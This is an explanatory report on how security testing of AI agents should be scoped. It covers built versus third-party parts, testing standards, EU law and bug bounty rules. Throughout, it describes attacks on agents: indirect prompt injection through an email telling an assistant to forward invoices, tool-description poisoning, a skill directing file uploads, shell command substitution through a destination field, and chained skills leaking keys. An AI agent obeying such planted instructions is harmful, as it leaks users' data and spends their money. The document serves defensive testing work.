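# What security testing of AI agents should cover: the parts an organisation builds and the parts it takes from others

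## The parts of an AI agent and who wrote them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. For example, an agent can buy a train ticket rather than just describe the trains. NIST, the US standards institute, similarly defines an agent system in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools and some discretion in using them.

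Few organisations write all of this themselves. They typically rent the model from an AI company, download some of the tools, copy a few prompts and configuration files from public repositories, and write the code that connects these parts. *AgentFlow* (2026), a paper on mapping agent programs from their source code, calls the result an agent supply chain, in which outsiders publish components that agents install, configure and call while they run. Security testers have to decide which parts to examine, and this is harder than for ordinary software because some parts are plain-language text and others can change after the test has ended.

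### One request from start to finish

In an invented example, staff at an engineering firm book business trips through an agent. The firm is the operator because it deploys the agent. An employee types that she needs a train to Rotterdam for a meeting a client proposed by email, and a hotel near the client's office.

Her message goes first to the orchestration code, ordinary software that passes text between the user, the model and the tools. This code assembles one long text for the model, containing the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, such as a price limit for hotels), the definitions of the available tools, any notes from earlier sessions, and her message. Each tool definition has a name, a plain-language description and a list of the inputs the tool expects. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the company's service inserts these definitions into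 the system message. The model therefore reads a tool's description in the same place as the operator's instructions, no matter who wrote the description.

The model runs on the AI company's servers and can only return output for other software to act on. Here it returns a tool call with the name `search_mail` and the argument "Rotterdam meeting". The orchestration code executes the call, appends the output and sends everything back to the model, which replies with another call or an answer for the employee. This loop can repeat many times for one request.

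The mail search comes from an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* page (2025) calls the firm's application the host. The host opens a separate connection to each server, withholds the full conversation from the servers and enforces the security policy. A server can run on the same machine as the host or on someone else's. The host requests the server's list of tools, passes it to the model and forwards the model's tool calls to the server. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* page (2026) allows the list to change over time, so a server may later offer a tool that nobody at the firm saw when the server was installed.

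The client's email gives a date and a street address. To plan the route, the model uses a skill, an installable package of instructions that extends an agent. A skill is a folder that, under the Agent Skills *Specification*, must contain a file named `SKILL.md` and may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. The agent loads the name and description of every installed skill at startup, a skill's full instructions once it activates that skill, and the other files only when the task needs them. The firm downloaded its itinerary skill from a registry called ClawHub. A registry is a public catalogue from which anyone can install components.

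The skill's instructions tell the agent to run a script and fill in the destination. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual arrangement, in which `SKILL.md` shows a command with placeholders and the agent fills them in from the user's request or from outside content. A command shell, which turns lines of text into instructions for the operating system, then runs the command with the user's privileges. Whatever the script prints goes back into the model's context. The script also imports several Python packages, which are libraries of ready-made code written by other people.

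The last tool is `book_trip`, which the firm's own developers wrote. It charges the ticket and the hotel to the company account. The orchestration code also saves a note that this employee prefers aisle seats. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, distinguishes between the memory of the current conversation, stores that last for a session, and stores that persist beyond it. Persistent stores matter for testing because a sentence saved today can influence a booking weeks later.

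### The inventory

The table lists who wrote each part of the travel agent, who can still change it, and when it enters the agent.

| Part | Who wrote it | Who can change it | When it enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration code | The firm | The firm | Build |
| System prompt | The firm, around a copied template | The firm | Build |
| Prompt template | A stranger, in a public repository | The firm, once it holds a copy | Build |
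| Booking tool `book_trip` | The firm | The firm | Build |
| MCP mail server | An independent developer, through a registry | The developer: with each update if it runs locally, at any time if it runs remotely | Installation; its tool list and results at run time |
| Itinerary skill | Another independent author | That author, with each update; the firm, in its own copy | Installation; its full text at run time |
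| Python packages | Many open-source maintainers | The maintainers, with each release that the firm or the skill accepts | Build, or installation along with the skill |
| Hosted model | An AI company | The AI company | Run time, over the network |
| Command shell | The maker of the operating system or agent framework | Its maker; the firm decides whether the agent may use it, and with which rights | Build; the commands at run time |
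| Memory | The agent, from conversations and tool results | Anyone whose text the agent stores | Run time |

In the table, "template" means any reusable prompt, chat format, configuration or starter project that somebody copies into an agent. If the original author later corrects a mistake, the firm's copy still contains it. No list of dependencies records where the copied text came from.

A flat list also leaves out the connections between components. A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a system's components, with their versions and origins. *AgentFlow* argues that the version for agents should also record which agents can invoke which tools, what resources those tools can access, how memory passes information along, and which guards protect high-impact actions. In the travel agent's list, the shell and the mail server are in separate rows, but an email can pass through the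 model and become part of a shell command.

### First-party to whom?

Suppose the itinerary skill contains a script that its author wrote carelessly and that imports an outdated package. Li and colleagues would classify the script as "first-party code", meaning the skill author's own, and the package as a "third-party dependency". The firm wrote neither, so it would class both as third-party components. The AI company, in turn, would class the firm's entire agent as someone else's product.

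Li and colleagues advise registries to give flaws in first-party code priority over alerts about dependencies. A reader at the firm who takes "first-party" to mean the firm's own code would conclude that `book_trip` comes first and the skill can wait. But the advice concerns the skill's scripts, which the firm downloaded from a stranger. An operator needs to know whose code is meant before it can use any finding about first-party flaws.

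Configuration also makes it harder to separate built parts from third-party ones. The firm did not write the shell, but it chose to connect the shell to the agent under a particular user account. A usable definition of a built component therefore has to include what the operator configured as well as what it wrote, so the permission to use the shell counts as built even though the shell itself is third-party. Chu's survey makes a similar distinction among the actors around an agent. The operator is responsible for tool permissions and for choosing servers and packages, while a separate class, the supply-chain actor, is responsible for their contents. The survey gives that class no trust by default.

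### Flaws, malice and hostile content

A vulnerability is a weakness that the author did not intend, whereas a malicious component was written or altered to do harm. The two can look alike. For example, an install instruction that fetches a script from an unpinned web address and immediately runs it may be careless or malicious. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) classifies such a command as a vulnerability when the author meant no harm. The distinction still matters to testers because it changes what they look for. To find a vulnerability, they look for a way that an outsider's input can cause damage. To find malice, they look for evidence of harmful behaviour, which the author may have tried to hide.

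An agent's components can be malicious without containing harmful code. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) distinguishes a code channel (harmful scripts) from an instruction channel (harmful directions in the text that the agent reads and follows). Its example of the instruction channel is a skill whose last step tells the agent to upload a data file to an outside address for "validation". Attackers can also plant instructions in a tool's description, which is called tool poisoning. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing the AI Agent* that the model takes in this description as trusted context.

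In other cases every component is sound. Suppose a stranger emails the employee and includes a line telling any assistant that reads the message to forward the latest invoices to a certain address. The mail server correctly returns the email, and the model may then follow the line as though the employee had typed it. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page, a document or an email. Chu ranks the sources of instructions, from most to least authority, as developer, operator, user and environment, and observes that most agents implicitly treat material from the environment as highly trusted even though it ranks last.

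Li and colleagues trace one such attack through a travel skill much like the firm's. The attacker controls only a piece of content with a destination field, and puts a command substitution in that field. This is shell syntax that makes the shell run an enclosed command first and paste in its output. The agent copies the field into the skill's `<city>` argument. If the agent starts the skill through a shell, the shell runs the attacker's command before the skill begins, so the attack works even if the skill has no flaw. If the hostile text does reach the skill, a carelessly written script may execute it, and even a carefully written one may pass it to a package with a known weakness. The attacker does the same thing in all three cases, but the party that configured the agent's runtime must fix the first, the skill author the second and a package maintainer the third.

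Harm can also come from combining skills that each have a legitimate purpose. Gandhi and colleagues describe a backup skill that copies login keys into a shared folder and a debugging skill, by another author, that uploads recent files from that folder to a public clipboard service. If an attacker's web page induces the agent to run them in that order, the keys become public, even though neither skill has changed. In a post on tool annotations (the labels with which a server describes its tools as, say, read-only), the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) conclude more generally that risk is a property of the session, not of any single server. They cite the programmer Simon Willison's rule of thumb that data theft becomes possible when an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The travel agent's mailbox contains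 both private data and untrusted content, and its shell can send information out. The maintainers add that unrestrained shell access is just as dangerous when it is built into the host as when it arrives through MCP.

### Ways of testing, and what limits them

Static analysis examines code for flaws without running it. A common form traces whether data can flow from a source, such as a command-line argument, to a dangerous operation, such as a call that executes commands, without passing an effective check. It scales to thousands of programs, but it tends to flag paths that no attacker can use, so a person has to confirm the results. A flaw is "reachable" if attacker-controlled input can trigger it in the agent as it is actually run, and confirming this usually requires running the code.

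Software composition analysis checks a project's declared dependencies and their version numbers against public lists of known vulnerabilities, in which most entries have a CVE number. For the travel agent, this would cover the Python packages but would find nothing wrong with `book_trip`, because no public list describes the firm's private code. The analysis also needs version numbers that a program can put in order. Yang and colleagues note that AI projects often don't provide these, and instead use build labels such as "b7824" or a "latest" tag that points to different versions over time.

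In penetration testing, people attack a running system with the owner's permission to see how far they can get. Red teaming usually gives the attackers more freedom and asks them to imitate a particular adversary; in AI, the term also covers attempts to talk a model or an agent into behaviour that its operator forbids. Both can use indirect prompt injection, for instance by sending the travel agent an email containing malicious instructions. Some weaknesses can hardly be found any other way. Yang and colleagues of Tencent Zhuque Lab, whose framework pairs each layer of an agent with a different testing method, observe that testers can learn whether an agent will reveal its system prompt or misuse its tools only by interacting with it at run time. NIST likewise separates the risks that agents share with other software, such as faulty authentication, from those that come with the model: hostile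 input, planted backdoors, and harmful behaviour by a model that nobody has tampered with.

No firm can apply every method to every row of the table, because its testers have a fixed number of days and their authority does not extend to other people's systems. They may attack `book_trip` without restriction. They may also run a copy of the skill in a sealed-off environment and read every line of it. To attack a mail server on its developer's machine, they need that developer's consent. They can ordinarily reach the hosted model only through the interface that the AI company sells.

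The firm could reasonably spend the testing days on the components it built. It has their source code and can fix what it finds, and nobody else will ever test `book_trip`. But a downloaded skill can run with the same privileges as the firm's own code, and perhaps nobody at the firm has read it. The testers could also test the whole agent with the third-party components in place, though a failure there may not show whose component failed. The scope is the written statement of what a test may examine, must examine and must leave alone. Because the testers' time and authority are limited, it has to settle in advance which parts they should examine and by which methods.

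## How standards, laws and test contracts set the scope

Before a penetration test starts, the client and the testers agree in writing on what the testers may do. NIST (2008) calls this agreement the rules of engagement and describes it as "detailed guidelines and constraints". The same practice applies when operators want their agents tested, and it assumes that everybody knows where one organisation's systems end and another's begin.

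### Whose permission a tester needs

The basic US text is NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115), from 2008. NIST recommends a written plan for every test, whoever carries it out. The plan should give the network addresses of the systems that testers may examine and list those they must leave alone, such as a payroll database that the organisation cannot risk disturbing. It should also set the type and depth of testing. If testers may crack passwords, for instance, the plan should specify how they will obtain those passwords. Rules of engagement contain the same information and also authorise acts that an organisation's policies normally forbid, such as attempts to break into a system.

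NIST says that if some of the client's systems sit on another company's network, the owner of that network "usually must also consent in writing" to the plan. It says a similar situation arises when several organisations share one machine. It also warns that a test run across someone else's network may look like a real attack to that network's security staff, and may break the provider's policies.

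Criminal law is another reason testers need a supplier's consent. CodeAnt AI, a company that sells security testing, explains that liability under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK Computer Misuse Act depends on whether the access was authorised. This is a vendor's summary of two complicated statutes, but it explains why the client's signature isn't enough. A client can agree to an intrusion into its own systems, but not on behalf of a supplier or the supplier's other customers, whose service the test might interrupt. The travel firm's testers would therefore need the consent of the mail server's developer.

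Test contracts usually exclude third-party systems by default. Ezel's *Penetration Testing Authorization*, a sample contract, puts third-party hosted systems "out of scope unless separate authorization is obtained" and also excludes the infrastructure underneath a client's cloud account. Suppliers can give permission in advance. According to its *r11.5 Internal and external penetration testing*, Amazon Web Services lets customers test permitted services without asking first. Bug bounty programmes also grant standing permission, under conditions that vary by company.

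NIST's plan also covers what testers should do if they find a real intruder. It should say whether testing stops and who may restart it. Such a discovery is rare in an ordinary test, but a tester who opens the itinerary skill and finds an instruction to upload files to an unknown address may have found an attack already under way. The firm then needs to know at once whether any employee's agent has followed the instruction, and it would lose days if the testers only reported the discovery in their final report.

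The consent rule also gives organisations a reason to test substitutes. NIST suggests that they consider testing a copy of a system when a test could disrupt the original or expose personal data, but adds that copies usually differ from the real system in ways that hide vulnerabilities. The firm could connect its agent to its own mail server and attack that server freely. It would learn a good deal about the agent, but nothing about how the developer has secured the real server.

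### Code that the client did not write

The payment card industry gives testers more direction than NIST does on bought software. Its standards council, PCI SSC, maintains PCI DSS, the security standard for organisations that handle card data. The council's separate *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015) recommends two kinds of test for "any software written by or specifically for the organization" that is in scope. An application-layer test looks for flaws in the program's design and code, and a network-layer test examines the surrounding services and how the client has configured them.

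For off-the-shelf web applications, such as a webmail interface, PCI SSC drops the application-layer test in most cases "as the entity is not responsible for the source code". The tester should still check that the client installed the software securely, switched off what it doesn't need and keeps it up to date. Likewise, the client need not retest the functions of payment applications that have passed PCI SSC's own validation programme, but does need to test how it has deployed them. The revised edition, PCI SSC's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2017), keeps both passages.

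This is the clearest written rule that separates built from third-party software, and half of it works well for agents. The client is still responsible for configuration, so the test would cover the travel firm's decision to give its agent a command shell. The exemption for source code is a poor fit. It makes sense when a product's maker has paying customers and a security team, and when the danger is mistakes rather than malice. A skill that a stranger uploaded to ClawHub may never have been checked and may be intended to cause harm. A network-layer test would also reveal very little about a skill, because a skill opens no ports and its most dangerous content may be a sentence in English.

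PCI SSC does not let a client exclude a system just by leaving it off the list. Testers must confirm that the barriers between networks "isolate all out-of-scope systems" from the systems that hold card data, and PCI SSC recommends that they actively look for ways through. The travel agent would fail a similar check because its mail server passes text into the context of a model that can call `book_trip`. Anyone who controls the server's output therefore has a possible route to the company account. To exclude the mail server on PCI SSC's terms, the firm would first have to show that hostile output from the server could not trigger a booking.

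PCI DSS is weaker on timing. It requires a test at least once a year and after any significant change, which includes installing new components, but each organisation decides what counts as significant. Unless its definition covers tools that a remote MCP server adds later, such a tool could go untested for up to a year.

For hosted services, PCI SSC advises the client to get the provider's approval for testing where the service agreement requires it. The scope may leave out the provider's infrastructure but may include any systems "managed, built, or utilized by the organization". The word "utilized" could cover a remote MCP server. PCI SSC excludes the web portals through which customers manage their hosting, unless the scope says otherwise, and expects the provider to test those portals and show customers the evidence. In conference slides hosted by PCI SSC (2022), testing inside third-party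 infrastructure is second on a list of the main difficulties in scoping cloud tests, followed by inaccurate inventories.

The current version of the card standard covers suppliers who refuse testing. WithPCI's *11.4.7 Additional requirement for multi-tenant service providers only* reproduces the rule for companies that serve many customers from shared systems. These providers must give customers either evidence of a comparable penetration test or "prompt access" to run their own. They may redact parts of the results, but what remains must prove that the test met the standard. According to the accompanying explanation, they "cannot forbid penetration testing" because a ban would leave customers' systems open to attack. The requirement became mandatory after 31 March 2025, but it binds only multi-tenant providers that undergo a PCI DSS assessment. An independent developer who runs a small mail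 server would therefore not normally have to give the travel firm evidence or access.

### Guidance written for agents

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of web application security risks, published a Top 10 for agentic applications in December 2025. OWASP describes the list as "practical, actionable guidance", so organisations don't have to follow it unless a contract or customer requires it. The list's fourth entry, ASI04, is "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities". In the newsletter *Angles of Attack*, disesdi quotes the entry's opening definition, which says these vulnerabilities arise when agents, tools and related artefacts "are provided by third parties" and may be malicious.

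Snyk's *Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities*, a training page from a security vendor, lists model weights, prompt templates, datasets, plugins, tool definitions, registries and update channels alongside ordinary packages. That list covers nearly every third-party row in the travel agent's inventory, including the copied template. A draft of the entry, OWASP's *ASI04*, gives the plainest reason for including so many kinds of parts. An agent loads many of its parts while it runs, which makes its logic "partially externalized and mutable", so other people hold some of what determines its behaviour and can change it.

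An operator who accepts ASI04 therefore has a good reason to put all these parts on its list of threats. It still has to decide which to attack, which to read and which to check only for a known origin. OWASP's *Resources Library* may help with that decision. It includes a red-teaming taxonomy, meant to give buyers and sellers of such tests a common vocabulary, and a table that maps 51 AI vulnerabilities to controls in established security frameworks.

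The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, wrote a red teaming guide for agents with the OWASP AI Exchange. The Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) summarises the guide, which has twelve threat categories, including supply chain vulnerabilities. In the supply chain test, testers check whether "compromised or manipulated tools, plugins, or data sources" affect the agent. The test targets the operator's agent, not the supplier's product. For the travel firm, testers could replace the mail server with a stand-in that returns hostile output and watch what the agent does. They would need only the firm's consent. The firm would learn how much damage a compromised mail server could do, but not how likely the real one is to be compromised.

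Even this test needs suitable software. The Alliance examined PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for attacking AI models, and reports that the toolkit does not itself run agents, call tools or check whether a system enforces its permissions. A PyRIT test could show that a model would write a harmful command, but testers would have to connect the real tools to learn whether the travel agent's shell would run it.

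Amazon's advice also focuses on connections. AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP02 Conduct context-aware penetration testing with multi-agent attack simulation*, part of its guidance for customers who build agents, warns against testing components in isolation. AWS says tests should cover the paths through which an agent calls its tools and the channels between agents, and it rates the risk of not doing this as high. It recommends its own automated product for most of the work, which is a reason to treat the risk rating with some caution. It says people must still add scenarios specific to agents by hand, such as poisoning an agent's memory through crafted tool output.

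AWS does not distinguish between tools the customer wrote and tools somebody else runs, and it does not discuss permission to test them. A path from the travel agent to its mail passes through another developer's server, so a firm that followed the advice literally on its live system would send attack traffic to a machine whose owner has not agreed to it. An automated tester that adapts to each response and chains its findings makes this more likely, which makes NIST's traditional list of excluded addresses more valuable.

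Other official advice does not cover testing. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, tells organisations to limit which plugins and connectors staff may enable, keep an inventory with version numbers, and ask suppliers how they handle patches and incidents. It also recommends technical precautions such as minimal access rights and checks on where packages came from. NIST's 2026 request for information on agent security invites public comment and sets no rules for testing.

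| Guidance | What it asks the operator to do about third-party parts |
|---|---|
| OWASP, entry ASI04 | Treat them as a named risk |
| Cloud Security Alliance, red teaming guide | Test how the agent behaves when such a part is compromised |
| AWS, advice on agents | Test the paths through tools, whoever wrote them |
| Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre | Keep an inventory, approve parts and question suppliers |
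| NIST's 2026 request for information | Nothing |

Whether the model itself is in scope depends on how an organisation obtains it. Schellman's *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024), an early set of scoping questions from a testing firm, says that providers such as OpenAI secure their own networks and access points. Their customers are responsible for protecting their access keys, handling the model's output safely and keeping logs. An organisation that hosts an open model itself should also check that nobody can reach the model without authorisation. If it trains or fine-tunes a model, Schellman wants testers to examine the training data, possible leaks of that data and the model's resistance to targeted attacks. The travel firm rents its model, so on this advice the AI company is responsible for most of the model testing.

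### One label for several kinds of attack

The term "supply chain" does not yet have a settled meaning for agents, as OWASP's own examples show. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the post that launched the list, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario give one real case for most of the entries. They file the GitHub MCP exploit under supply chain vulnerabilities and the Amazon Q case under tool misuse. Yet the Amazon Q case began when an outsider altered the code of a coding assistant before users received it, which most security people would call a supply chain attack. In the GitHub case, the attacker planted text in a public place where an agent would read it, and nobody altered the server.

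Filing the GitHub attack under ASI04, the supply chain entry, can be defended. One incident can fit several entries: "tool misuse" describes what the agent went on to do, whereas "supply chain" describes where the trouble came in, which was a third party's server that delivered the hostile text. But ASI04 then covers very different things, and disesdi remarks that it is hard to call it a single threat. According to *OWASP ASI04 Explained*, a commentary by the security firm Zealynx, the worked case in OWASP's document is the Postmark attack of September 2025, which illustrates the impersonation of an MCP server. A tester might detect an impostor by examining the package and its origin, but the same examination of GitHub's server would have found nothing malicious.

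Some researchers extend the term "supply chain" further. *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (2026), which has "runtime supply chains" in its subtitle, includes data sources and memory stores among the things an adversary can manipulate without touching the model or the infrastructure. *SOK*, a paper that classifies attacks on running agents, has a category of "data supply chain attacks" for untrusted data that agents take in. In this usage, the client's email to the travel firm is part of the supply chain, just like the skill and the Python packages.

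The different meanings of "supply chain attack" can change what a contract covers. A firm and its testers might agree to exclude such attacks because suppliers should answer for their own products. Under the traditional meaning, this excludes tampered packages. If the testers follow the launch post, they may also leave out hostile text that arrives through an uncompromised MCP server. If they follow the researchers, they could skip malicious emails, even though the firm can send those to itself without anyone's permission and has good reason to find out what its agent would do with them. A scope that names the part and the route, such as "hostile text in messages that the mail server returns", avoids this ambiguity.

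### Duties under EU law

Two EU regulations impose duties that extend to the parts an organisation gets from suppliers. The AI Act places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, which include software for selecting job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness. An engineering firm's agent would fall into this category if it screened CVs, but ordinarily not if it only booked travel.

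Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, security measures must address attacks on training data and on pre-trained components used in training. The article doesn't list plugins, skills or tool descriptions, but its general wording seems to cover them, since an attacker who controls a tool description may well be able to alter the system's output. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system as part of managing its risks. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts its name to it. This duty applies to the finished system, and the Act does not require the provider to attack each supplied component separately.

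Article 25 requires the provider and any third party that supplies tools, services or components for the system to specify in a written agreement "the necessary information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance" that the provider needs in order to comply. "Technical access" could include permission to run a penetration test, although the parties still have to agree on what is necessary. The duty does not apply to people who publish tools or components, other than general-purpose AI models, under a free and open-source licence. If the CV agent used a free skill from a public registry, the agent's provider would still have to meet Article 15 but would have no right to help from the skill's author.

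These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review (July 2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amending law has moved the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and the later one to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers who place hardware or software on the EU market. The Act would cover the travel firm if the firm sold its agent as a product, but not if it only used the agent in-house. Article 13 requires manufacturers to "exercise due diligence when integrating components sourced from third parties", and expressly includes open-source components that nobody sells. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must also report it to whoever maintains the component and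 deal with it in its own product.

The Act's preamble makes the amount of due diligence depend on the risk, and a test is not always needed. Its examples of due diligence include checking whether a component receives regular security updates, looking it up in vulnerability databases and running additional security tests. The manufacturer must also draw up a software bill of materials that covers at least the top-level dependencies, and must regularly test the security of its product.

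The Act defines a component as software or hardware, and software as something that consists of computer code. A skill's scripts clearly qualify, but its plain-English instructions arguably don't, even though the agent may follow them just as it would a program. A manufacturer could therefore scan the scripts, skip the `SKILL.md` file and claim to have examined every component. The general duty to deliver a secure product would rebut that claim, but the due diligence rule alone might not. The duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents has applied since 11 September 2026, and the rules on due diligence and testing apply from 11 December 2027.

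### Responsibility for a part and permission to test it

The rules on scope deal with two separate issues, permission and responsibility. NIST's consent rule covers whose agreement a tester needs before attacking a system. PCI SSC exempts bought applications because the client cannot be expected to repair source code that isn't its own. For some parts of the travel agent, permission and responsibility lead to different answers about what to test. A contract that treats them as one issue can leave out parts that the client could easily have tested.

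The firm wrote `book_trip` and runs it, so it is both responsible for the tool and free to test it. The downloaded skill's author is responsible for its script, but the firm can generally test its own copy without asking. (A commercial licence may forbid taking a program apart, so somebody should check the terms.) A contract that excludes "third-party components" would rule out this testing for no legal reason. One that excludes "systems hosted by third parties", the wording in Ezel's sample, would still let testers examine the skill.

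If the remote mail server leaks employees' messages, the firm will have to answer to those employees, since it chose the server and gave it access to their mail. But the firm has no authority to break into the server to look for the leak. It can ask the developer for test results, as the card standard entitles some customers to do, or require access for testing in the contract. If the developer refuses both, the firm can still have its testers feed the agent hostile output from a stand-in server, and use the results to decide how much of the company's mail the real server should be able to access.

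## Which vulnerability reports vendors accept

A bug bounty programme pays outsiders who find flaws in a company's products and report them privately. The company decides which reports qualify for payment, so the programme's rules show which flaws it treats as its responsibility. Researchers have less reason to look for flaws that a supplier won't pay for, so an operator may be the only one testing for them.

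A company may still fix a flaw it does not pay for. Google's bounty for AI products excludes complaints about what a model says, but *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) asks people to send these through the product's own feedback channel. That channel records the model version and the context, which Google's staff need to diagnose and retrain the model. OpenAI gave a similar reason for excluding model behaviour in an early version of its security bounty rules, namely that such behaviour rarely comes down to "individual, discrete bugs" that somebody can fix directly.

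### Code from other people

OpenAI's first bug bounty, opened in 2023, covered the ChatGPT plugins that OpenAI had made and those that users made for themselves. Security Affairs reported that plugins developed by anyone else were out of scope. OpenAI moved some way from that position in March 2026, when it added a second programme for abuse and safety risks. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that this programme accepts flaws in connectors and MCP integrations that attackers can use to cause material harm. Rewards go up to $7,500. OpenAI's announcement (2026) requires anyone testing MCP risks to comply with any third parties' terms of service. A researcher may therefore show that ChatGPT mishandles hostile output from a mail server, but still needs the server owner's permission to attack the server itself.

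Microsoft made a larger change in December 2025. Until then, each of its bounties had a defined scope for a particular product or service. Microsoft's *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* (2025) announced a policy called "In Scope by Default", which makes critical vulnerabilities eligible for an award if they have a "direct and demonstrable impact" on the company's online services, whether Microsoft, another company or an open-source project wrote the code. Microsoft's reasons are that attackers don't care who owns the code they exploit, and that vulnerabilities often emerge "at the seams where components interact".

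The policy can reward reports of flaws in code that Microsoft didn't write, but only if the flaws affect Microsoft's own services. A flaw in an open-source library could earn an award if it let an attacker read other people's mail in Microsoft 365, but not if it harmed only the travel firm's agent. Microsoft's bounty rules for its Copilot assistant also exclude vulnerabilities in applications that users create, so a customer who builds an agent on a Microsoft service shouldn't expect the bounty to cover the parts the customer built.

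According to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*, the policy has brought in more than 300 additional reports and over $800,000 in awards. These awards are about 4% of the more than $20 million Microsoft paid in bounties over the year. The share for third-party code is probably smaller, because the policy also brought more of Microsoft's own cloud services into scope.

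Google's rules for the open-source software it publishes also cover third-party dependencies, but the researcher must first report the flaw to the package's owner, and may tell Google no earlier than 30 days after the owner has fixed it. The researcher must also show that an attacker can trigger the flaw in Google's own project. This order is fair to the package's author. If the package is abandoned, however, the rules, read literally, would never let the researcher report the flaw to Google, because nobody will publish the fix that starts the 30 days.

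Google has since begun requiring stronger proof for some of these reports. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) explains that AI-generated submissions had often contained invented accounts of how an attacker could trigger a flaw.

Google excludes flaws in the outside platforms on which it builds its software, because it cannot authorise research on other companies' property. It does welcome reports about how it has configured or integrated those platforms. Google's main bounty programme also offers no reward for flaws in Google-branded websites that its vendors operate.

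### Hostile text and the user's own choices

OpenAI's safety programme covers indirect prompt injection, which it calls third-party prompt injection, if the attack makes an agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information and works at least 50% of the time. This threshold spares OpenAI's staff from investigating results they cannot reproduce, but it is a poor measure of danger. Suppose an injected email succeeds against the travel agent only one time in five. If an attacker sends it to ten employees and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The firm's testers should report such an attack even though its success rate is well below OpenAI's threshold.

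SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections are out of scope, but that the programme pays for attacks that change a victim's account or leak sensitive data without approval. Google probably pays based on an attack's effect, regardless of the method. An email that makes an assistant answer in rhyme would earn nothing, while one that makes it forward the inbox might qualify. Microsoft's rules for Microsoft 365 Copilot similarly exclude prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone except the attacker.

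Even a serious attack can be ineligible for a reward if the company already knows about it. Willison reports that Google listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection as "known issues" in Antigravity, its programming tool, while it worked on fixes, so researchers could not claim rewards for reporting them. Google has little reason to pay repeatedly for the same discovery, but users remain exposed until the flaws are fixed, and outsiders lose an incentive to look for variants.

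Companies are also reluctant to pay when the user had a chance to prevent the harm. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, states the principle for its coding assistant as "Copilot proposes; you decide." If hostile text influences a suggestion and the user approves it, the report is not eligible. The researcher has to show that the tool applied the change without its normal confirmation step. This is reasonable when a programmer reviews a short edit, but less convincing when an employee has already clicked through a dozen booking confirmations that morning.

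The companies agree most on excluding misconfiguration by the user. Microsoft's Copilot rules exclude vulnerabilities that result from it, and under its CVE policy, OpenAI (2025) does not assign CVE numbers to misconfigurations. OpenAI's safety bounty programme may be more lenient, because DIGIT reports that it accepts MCP integrations that attackers can get "misconfigured" in ways that cause real harm. Google's open-source rules exclude flaws caused when another developer configures a Google library insecurely, or passes unchecked input to a function documented as needing checked input. But they accept "bad defaults or insecure code examples" as flaws in Google's own product.

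| Kind of report | Accepted | Not accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party plugins and MCP servers | SecurityWeek on OpenAI: flaws in MCP integrations that cause material harm. Microsoft: critical flaws that affect its online services | Google's open-source programme: flaws in outside platforms used for building software |
| Open-source dependencies | Google: if triggered in its own project, 30 days after a fix. Microsoft: if critical to its online services | Microsoft's Copilot programme: third-party flaws without a qualifying effect on the service |
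| Prompt injection through a connected tool | OpenAI: if it causes harm and works at least half the time. SecurityWeek on Google: attacks that alter accounts or leak data | Microsoft: if only the attacker is affected. GitHub: if the user approved the change |
| Misconfiguration by the user | DIGIT on OpenAI: some MCP integrations, if real harm follows | Microsoft: no bounty. OpenAI: no CVE number. Google: no reward if another developer misconfigured its library |

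### The dispute over MCP's local transport

In 2026 Anthropic, which created MCP, rejected a report whose validity depended on whether the fault lay in a bad default or with a careless developer. The report concerned STDIO, the transport that MCP uses when the server runs on the same machine as the host. The host starts the server as a program, then exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, the text streams that an operating system gives every program. The host gets the command that starts the server from its configuration. For the travel firm's mail server, this might be `python mail_server.py`.

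The danger arises when an outsider can influence that command. Suppose the firm's developers add a web page where staff register new MCP servers by typing the command that starts them. Anyone who reaches the page can enter a command that downloads and runs a program of their choice, and the host will execute it with the host's privileges.

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a critical, systemic vulnerability at the core of MCP. Tom's Hardware locates the problem in the reference software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made code that developers use to build MCP products. These kits pass user-controlled input to command execution without checking it, so every product built on them is exposed by default. OX says it repeatedly recommended root-level fixes, and that Anthropic declined to change the protocol's architecture because the behaviour was "expected". Anthropic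 did update its security notes to tell developers to use STDIO adapters with caution.

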